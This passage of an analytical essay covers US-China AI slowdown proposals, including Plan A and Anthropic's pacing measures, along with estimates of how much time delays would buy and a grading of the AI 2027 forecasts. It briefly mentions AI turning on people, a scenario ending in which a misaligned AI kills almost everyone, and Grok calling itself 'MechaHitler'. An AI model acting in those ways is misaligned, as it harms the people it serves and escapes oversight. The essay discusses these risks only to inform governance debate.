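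These measures would slow a hidden project, but they would not stop someone from publishing a far more efficient way to train AI. If someone did, the estimate of a decade would be much too long. The AI Futures Project is also unsure of the estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that their uncertainty remains substantial.

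### If the deal breaks down

Arms agreements seldom last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after the two countries fell out over Ukraine. If Plan A collapsed, the outcome could be worse than if it had never existed. Countries would have kept building data centres during the slowdown, so they would resume the race with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and AI would improve faster than it would have in 2029.

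The scenario's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles are reversed. Kokotajlo also suggests off switches that the rival controls. With either method, both sides should end up with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

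This borrows from the proposal for deterrence by sabotage but avoids some of its problems. Each country knows where its rival's new data centres are and has agreed in advance to their destruction, so neither has to guess when to strike or rely on a cyberattack that might fail. But troops would have to advance on a great power's most valuable property during a crisis. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying chips in a third country would be bloodless, whereas an attack on American or Chinese soil could start a world war.

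Tom Davidson calls the build-up of computing power under Plan A "dry tinder". Thomas Larsen, a co-author, accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are dangerous enough to justify moving quickly, and if verification and the threat of destruction both work. If any of these conditions fails, the build-up makes a later race more dangerous for little benefit.

### Objections to the plan

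AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S, which aims to avoid the dangers of AI by stopping its development altogether, but prefers Plan A. It argues that a total halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade, leaving the world with the same unsolved problem and another race, whereas under Plan A expert-level AIs would have been working on alignment in the meantime. The choice depends on how long a treaty would last and on whether more capable AI would help with safety before it became dangerous itself, so someone who trusts treaties more than AI systems should prefer Plan S.

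*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing and threaten to destroy it, but barely covers how they would make decisions. This gap is serious because the two countries would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the limit on capability, and their experts could easily disagree about whether a model was safe. If the only way to overrule the other side is to end the deal and destroy the data centres, small disputes will either go unsettled or become very dangerous.

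The plan also needs an American president who wants it. AI 2040 expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose their secrets and their lead, but assumes the president overcomes it. Csaba Tóth, commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), doubts that politicians would accept the idea of a race to superintelligence. If they did, Tóth thinks they would be more likely to take over the companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China.

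AI 2040 gives better reasons for thinking China would agree. China is behind, so a deal that lets everyone catch up offers it a tie in a race it would otherwise expect to lose. For the same reason, a deal would be harder to reach if the United States lost its lead.

When asked how Plan A could fail, Kokotajlo and his coauthors often answer that the present course is worse. Kokotajlo accepts about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, and thinks that under current conditions AI is more likely than not to turn on people. The comparison is reasonable for readers who share his estimate of the present danger, but much less persuasive for anyone who puts it at 5 percent. It also doesn't answer Davidson's objection, since a failed Plan A could leave the world worse off than no plan.

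Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese developers, who rely heavily on American advances. Distillation supports this argument to some extent, though Chinese companies also make their own advances.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

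On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

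Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI capabilities, partly because progress had been extremely fast since the summer. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

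*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had publicly agreed by that evening. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it would lose sales in a slowdown without gaining any safety advantage over a rival.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing down. A leader has less to lose from a pause, as in the moratorium model, where the laggard refuses. But Anthropic's rivals also agreed, at least in words. Amodei partly accepts Karpf's main complaint, that the industry should not be left to police itself, since he wants legislation.

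*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined that legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block dangerous training, internal use or releases. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successors.

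Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law:

- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
- As an experiment, it would not use a new frontier model for research on capabilities in the first 14 days after training.

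Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to safety-related projects.

As with Mythos Preview, the pause on releases keeps rivals from using the new models, while Anthropic can use them for its capabilities research after two weeks. If the pause lasted for months, it could widen Anthropic's lead.

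On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is calculated from pretraining loss and is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower figure means better prediction. One advantage of perplexity is that it is a single number companies can compute in the same way.

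Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without improving its general prediction of text. Such a limit might have missed the gains in mathematics that DeepSeek's R1 made through reinforcement learning.

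### Why six weeks might amount to three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The gap is so large because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Its staff can continue their research in November and December with the models they already have, so the run that starts in January will use better methods than one that had started on time. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given during the six-week delay.

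A rough calculation shows how small that loss can be. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's study that existing models make Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose the next model would raise this to 1.8. With the existing models, Anthropic would make as much progress in 42 days as it would have made with the new one in 42 × 1.7 ÷ 1.8 = 39.7 days, a loss of just over two days. If the new model would have raised the figure to 2, the loss would be about six days. Lifland thinks the published estimate is slightly too low, but even a threefold error would leave the loss far below six weeks.

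A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table shows median delays. Lifland's figures for the waiting periods assume that the leading developers keep to them throughout the acceleration.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
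|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

During each wait, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The statistician Olle Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers even that far too little. If Gould and Bostock are right, the real delay would be less than half as long.

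In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, however, and how much each generation of AI speeds up the next is uncertain. If the speedup is larger than the model assumes, a wait would provide more time.

The six-week delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to protect the weights and improve the alignment of one particular model, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of work by more than 100 additional people could help with both security and alignment. The estimate of two to three days shows that the delay will not give the rest of the world time to prepare, but it is little evidence of whether the next Claude will be safer.

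Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. He reads Amodei as suggesting that a slowdown at home could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that much would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "authoritarian states" might then build advanced AI first.

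### Washington's response

The Trump administration has accepted some testing of frontier models but resisted binding limits. On 3 August it finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not publish the framework, the tests or a starting date. Amodei says that a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies.

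President Trump's statements have varied. The Associated Press reported that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" two days after Amodei's September essay. In November he said he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but Bloomberg later quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Axios reported that David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies write to protect themselves from competitors. That concern is fair for costly tests and licences, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups, but it applies less to a waiting period, which would mainly hold back the companies with the most capable models.

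### China and the September summit

Chinese commentators have described slowing down as a way to contain China, and Amodei's essays are easy to read that way. He wants cooperation on safety, but he wants to keep the export controls and to stop authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. If the United States and China slowed down equally under those terms, China would stay behind. Eleven days before Amodei's second essay, the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

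Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Plan A addresses the same problem by giving up the American lead. That is a far better offer to China than anything the companies or the White House proposed in 2026, but it would be far harder to win support for in Washington.

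Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but that the leaders might cooperate on a few of the most dangerous risks.

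Campbell's forecast was nearly right. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, steps that Amodei welcomed. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts described AI as a shared risk but expected competition to continue.

A hotline could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, though it does not limit what either country builds. It resembles the back channel that all four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished they had. If the two governments ever wanted to slow down together, they would next need a way to verify compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published two months after the summit, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

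## How well the scenarios have predicted events, and the limits of the method

The estimates of how much time a slowdown would gain come largely from the AI Futures Project, so the group's forecasting record matters. Its earlier scenario, AI 2027, predicted dates and quantities for 2025 and 2026, and the group has since checked many of these predictions.

### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and calculated a pace for each. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall figure for 2025 was about 0.65. In July 2026, with more data, they put it closer to 0.75. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 0.7 to 0.9, depending on which measures they included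 and how they combined them.

The method of averaging matters about as much as the extra data. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February grading concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got 0.58 to 0.66. Their choice is sensible because they are more interested in what AI can do than in how many chips it uses, but by the simpler average AI 2027 was only a little too fast.

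At 0.65 times the pace AI 2027 predicted, the scenario's main events would happen one to two years late. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, 21 months before its takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence was due to begin. At the slower pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

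In the table below, the September 2026 revenue figures come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The rest come from the AI 2027 team's own gradings.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
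| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | 6 months | 4 months on one index, probably more |
| China begins merging its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

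Many of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants that few people used, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. The scenario may have been wrong to predict that AI systems would no longer misbehave in public as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though Lifland and Kokotajlo were unsure whether to count this against the prediction because users had partly provoked it.

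The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and a verdict such as "fairly accurate" is vague enough to allow generous grading. But the team also admitted that one passage it got right was an easy prediction, since it was already true when published. So far, the scenario has predicted the technology more accurately than the race. Its clearest errors were to give one American company a comfortable lead at home and to expect China to unite its developers behind a single project, neither of which has happened.

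An error in a graph makes the coding forecast harder to grade. The AI 2027 team published a graph of expected growth in METR's time horizon, here at 80 percent reliability, which is one of the most important inputs to the team's forecasts. The curve did not match any trajectory from the team's model. Progress has been 0.66 times as fast as on that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the model, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Since readers saw the faulty curve, 0.66 is the fairer grade for the team's public forecast. The 1.04 figure is a better test of the model, although the team worked out the correction only after publication.

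### Behind on one measure and ahead on another

The progress multiplier, the speed-up in algorithmic progress that comes from AI help, had the worst result in the February grading. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the multiplier was only 17 percent of the predicted figure by the team's own estimate, and that the overall 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. A reply to the post pointed out that company revenue, which does reflect practical use, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

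Part of the shortfall comes from overestimating how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. AI Futures Project explains that it made this error because it published AI 2027 before seeing METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Suppose the team thought AI was making research 10 percent faster at the start of the year and expected that to reach 20 percent by the end. If the true figure rose from 0 to 10 percent, it grew as much as expected but ended the year at the level the team had assumed for the start.

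Nine months after that grading, the position had reversed: on 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that the AI-driven speed-up METR had found at Anthropic was five months ahead of AI 2027. Benchmarks, revenue and research speed need not move together. Revenue depends on customers and on chips to serve them, and a model can sell well before it does much for research. A quantity that starts small and doubles every few months can also go from far behind to ahead between gradings. Different people made the two estimates of research speed, using different evidence, so some of the apparent jump may reflect a change in measurement.

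The five-month figure also depends heavily on the method used to convert METR's estimate. AI 2027 attributes half of AI progress to algorithms, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4 (½ + ½ × 2.4 = 1.7). OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027. By this cruder method, Anthropic in October 2026 was at most three months ahead. At the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.2, the multiplier would be 1.4. OpenBrain passes that level by early 2026, which would put Anthropic more than half a year behind. METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish that reality is ahead of the scenario on this measure, but it makes the February result look out of date.

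### How the authors' dates moved

The AI 2027 team moved its forecasts later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had an even chance of arriving.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
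| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers greatly overstated how far the team pushed back its forecast in January because they compared its old most likely year, 2027, with its new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved much more in earlier years, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecast moved because METR's coding measure had been doubling faster than the team thought, and because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the length of task he expected an automated coder to have to handle from three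 years to one.

The August update added another method, based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers using AI worked at twice normal speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as a rough reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date would be November 2027. Kokotajlo was encouraged that this method agreed with two others, based on task length and revenue, but he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

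In the November update, which followed METR's report, all the authors thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. His version of the model had also put the chance of a speed-up as large as METR's figure by November at less than 4 percent. If that figure is right, the model had a serious fault, but the team could not confidently identify it.

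One of its new forecasts used only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one simulation in 25 matched. When the team also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. Simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace. The revisions support that criticism to some extent. Forecasters who use new evidence promptly should not be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later, but the AI 2027 team moved its forecast later several times in a row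 and then earlier several times in a row. The series is short enough that this pattern could also be due to chance.

### How other forecasters did

Todd's October 2026 scoring of the previous 18 months of forecasts suggests that most people did worse. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world politics, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

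| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

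The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd partly blames a habit of reading test scores on the wrong scale, since a rise from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

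Forecasters look less cautious when they are scored on different questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that survey participants overestimated progress on benchmarks. They expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best was 81 percent. Todd's scoring includes most of 2026, when progress was faster, and several of its questions come from mathematics and coding, where progress was fastest. Like most forecasters, Todd also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and judges that this was right.

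Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. However, progress in this period was faster than nearly everyone expected, so a deliberately fast scenario would have done well even if its reasoning were poor. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. A pace of 0.75 therefore doesn't reflect badly on the team, but it fits less well with the team's slower medians, since at that pace an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

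Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is better evidence of skill, since far fewer people then expected anything like today's AI. Astral Codex Ten praises it extravagantly but lists errors. The United States imposed chip controls in 2022, not in 2024 as the scenario predicted, AI learned to beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. The scenario is famous partly because it succeeded, and people have forgotten most of the scenarios that failed.

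Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also described a race with China, has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. That error weakens the essay's argument about China, because a secret American lead matters less if anyone can download a model close to the frontier.

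### The cost of detail

A story with ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has an 11 percent chance of happening in full. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about AI 2027, Lifland accepts a lower chance of being right in exchange for a more detailed story. For example, the team had to give its fictional AI specific goals, and thought the ones it chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

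Choosing the most likely event at each step also makes a scenario too calm. If a shocking event has a 3 percent chance each month, the most likely outcome in any month is that nothing shocking happens, but over two years there is about a 52 percent chance of at least one. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should probably have included more wild events, though critics would then have had more to attack. The same procedure can make a timeline too fast, because each long delay is unlikely but a project with many stages usually has some.

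The 11 percent figure is too low if the earlier steps make the later ones more likely. If the first step has an 80 percent chance, and each later one has a 95 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 50 percent chance. A plan based on the story may also need only two or three of its steps to be right. For example, a company deciding whether to protect its model weights needs to know whether a state might steal them, but the month in which the story places the theft hardly matters.

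Detail also makes a scenario easier to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes a method in which forecasters write a detailed trajectory, check whether events are roughly following it, and move the remaining dates earlier or later to match. This adjustment assumes that the pace measured before AI does most of the research will still apply afterward. The AI 2027 team had warned that after 2026 the real pace could be five times faster or slower than in its story, so two years of good grades provide little support for the later events, which readers find most frightening.

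### Who chooses what happens

Scenario writers also have to decide how each turning point goes, such as the committee vote in AI 2027. Lifland says the team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look too confident. But two endings can suggest that there are only two choices, and the team could easily have written a third in which the theft fails or another American company catches up.

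The work of rewriting also influences the plot. Lifland says that moving the takeoff to 2028 or halving its speed would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes as its supporting forecasts developed. A facilitator has similar power over the plot of a game, but uses it faster and with less chance for anyone to object.

However, writers can learn from the branches they fail to write. The team spent a long time trying to write a slowdown that would work even if two or three months were not enough to make AI safe. Lifland recalls that every version needed political events the team found hard to believe. The team learned from this how much its hopeful ending depended on luck, which it might not have learned from a general argument about the need for more time.

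Critics can also rewrite the parts of a published scenario that they disagree with. The AI 2027 team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones people wrote. Readers still have little to compare with the team's choices.

### Players and leaders

Players in a role-play may not behave like the people they represent. Understanding AI describes a role-play that Kokotajlo organised at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley where many attendees already expected AGI soon. A real president would also hear from people who doubt AGI altogether, and would have to consider voters, allies and other crises. Similar exercises informed AI 2027, so any habits their players shared could have influenced the scenario.

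Former officials make better substitutes, and games are most useful where it matters least who is playing. If a group cannot tell whether a company has built AGI, or who launched a cyberattack, a real cabinet would have trouble with the same gap in the evidence. The group's decisions reveal much less about what that cabinet would do. Organisers can also repeat the exercise with different kinds of player to see which results recur. If sceptics, enthusiasts and diplomats all break the same treaty, the treaty is probably weak.

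### Too few runs

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing. Even if RAND had chosen the groups at random, the true share that would want one could still be as low as 47 percent, because at that share four out of four would happen about one time in 20. Teams in all 43 runs of Intelligence Rising refused to delay a finished AI, which raises the lower limit to 93 percent for that result. But the calculation assumes independent runs, and those games shared their rules and a few facilitators. More games with the same rules would make the figure more precise, but would not make it a better estimate of how governments would act.

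A single game can show that something can go wrong. If an agreement fails in one game because it doesn't define deployment, that is enough reason to define it in the next draft. But predicting that leaders will probably do what players often did requires evidence from outside the game.

### One history

A correct prediction doesn't confirm a scenario's explanation for it. AI 2027 was about right on how far behind Chinese models would be in mid-2026, but wrong that China would by then be uniting its developers. The causes of real events are also hard to test, because nobody can rerun 2025 without DeepSeek's R1 to see whether Nvidia's shares would have fallen anyway.

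Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are even harder to test. In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow down and AGI arrives late, nobody will know exactly how accurate the dates would have been. The clarification still helps, because a forecast that mixes predictions of technical progress with guesses about politics is harder to learn from when it fails.

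Researchers can partly overcome this limit with models and games, which they can repeat with one thing changed. They could give half the groups in an exercise a six-month American lead and the other half a two-month lead, then compare how many in each half recommend a pause. This would be good evidence of how the size of the lead affects those players. Applying the result to a real government would still require judgement, because a government may respond differently from the players.

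### Do race scenarios help create a race?

Race scenarios could also influence the events they describe. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one, and warn that developers may cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict may rise. They look for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation instead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that the idea of an AI arms race was itself creating new risks.

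Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since developed the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He mainly criticises the belief that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a permanent advantage, which he considers a distortion that could become self-fulfilling. Amadori and colleagues quote him as accepting that AI may at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects to governments acting now as though such a race were already under way.

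The argument is that analysts' descriptions of a race convince American officials, who then restrict chip sales or loosen safety rules in order to win, and that Chinese leaders speed up because they see those policies as an American attempt to dominate. In a trust dilemma, where a state races only because it expects its rival to, a persuasive story could cause a race without changing any fact about AI. In the version of Katzke and Futerman's game where being left behind is very bad, a state needs to be 58 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. A scenario that lowered its confidence from 65 to 50 percent would make it race. With their original payoffs, 11 percent is enough, so the same scenario would make no difference.

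Good evidence supports the American links. Transformer describes how officials in the Biden administration came to see AGI as a race that China must not win, and used chips as the choke point. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls a later result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that a country should minimise any rule that might slow its developers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which denies that a race to AGI has begun, notes that OpenAI has cited competition with China to argue against copyright restrictions. A company can benefit from this argument whether or not anyone is racing.

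The effect of AI 2027 itself is harder to find. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he had read it, but the interview doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind in the White House. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the scenario's race ending, the same worry leads a fictional committee to continue, and almost everyone dies. But Vance had told a summit in Paris that February, two months before AI 2027 appeared, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Chip controls, the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project and Trump's order for an AI action plan also came before the scenario.

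AI 2027 may also have encouraged restraint. Lifland believes it brought people into AI safety work, and AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He was campaigning for a slowdown by then. Warnings can lead people to prevent the events they predict. Analysts who kept quiet about a race for fear of encouraging one would also leave governments unprepared if the race was real.

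The Chinese link has the least support. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. But by August 2026, nearly four years after the first chip controls and 16 months after AI 2027, the AI 2027 team had seen no sign of the national effort it had predicted. Chinese officials have responded in other ways, such as preparing sanctions and supporting domestic chips, but American restrictions would give them reason to do so even if nobody had written a scenario. Records of their discussions would be much better evidence than the timing of public policies, but outsiders don't have those records.
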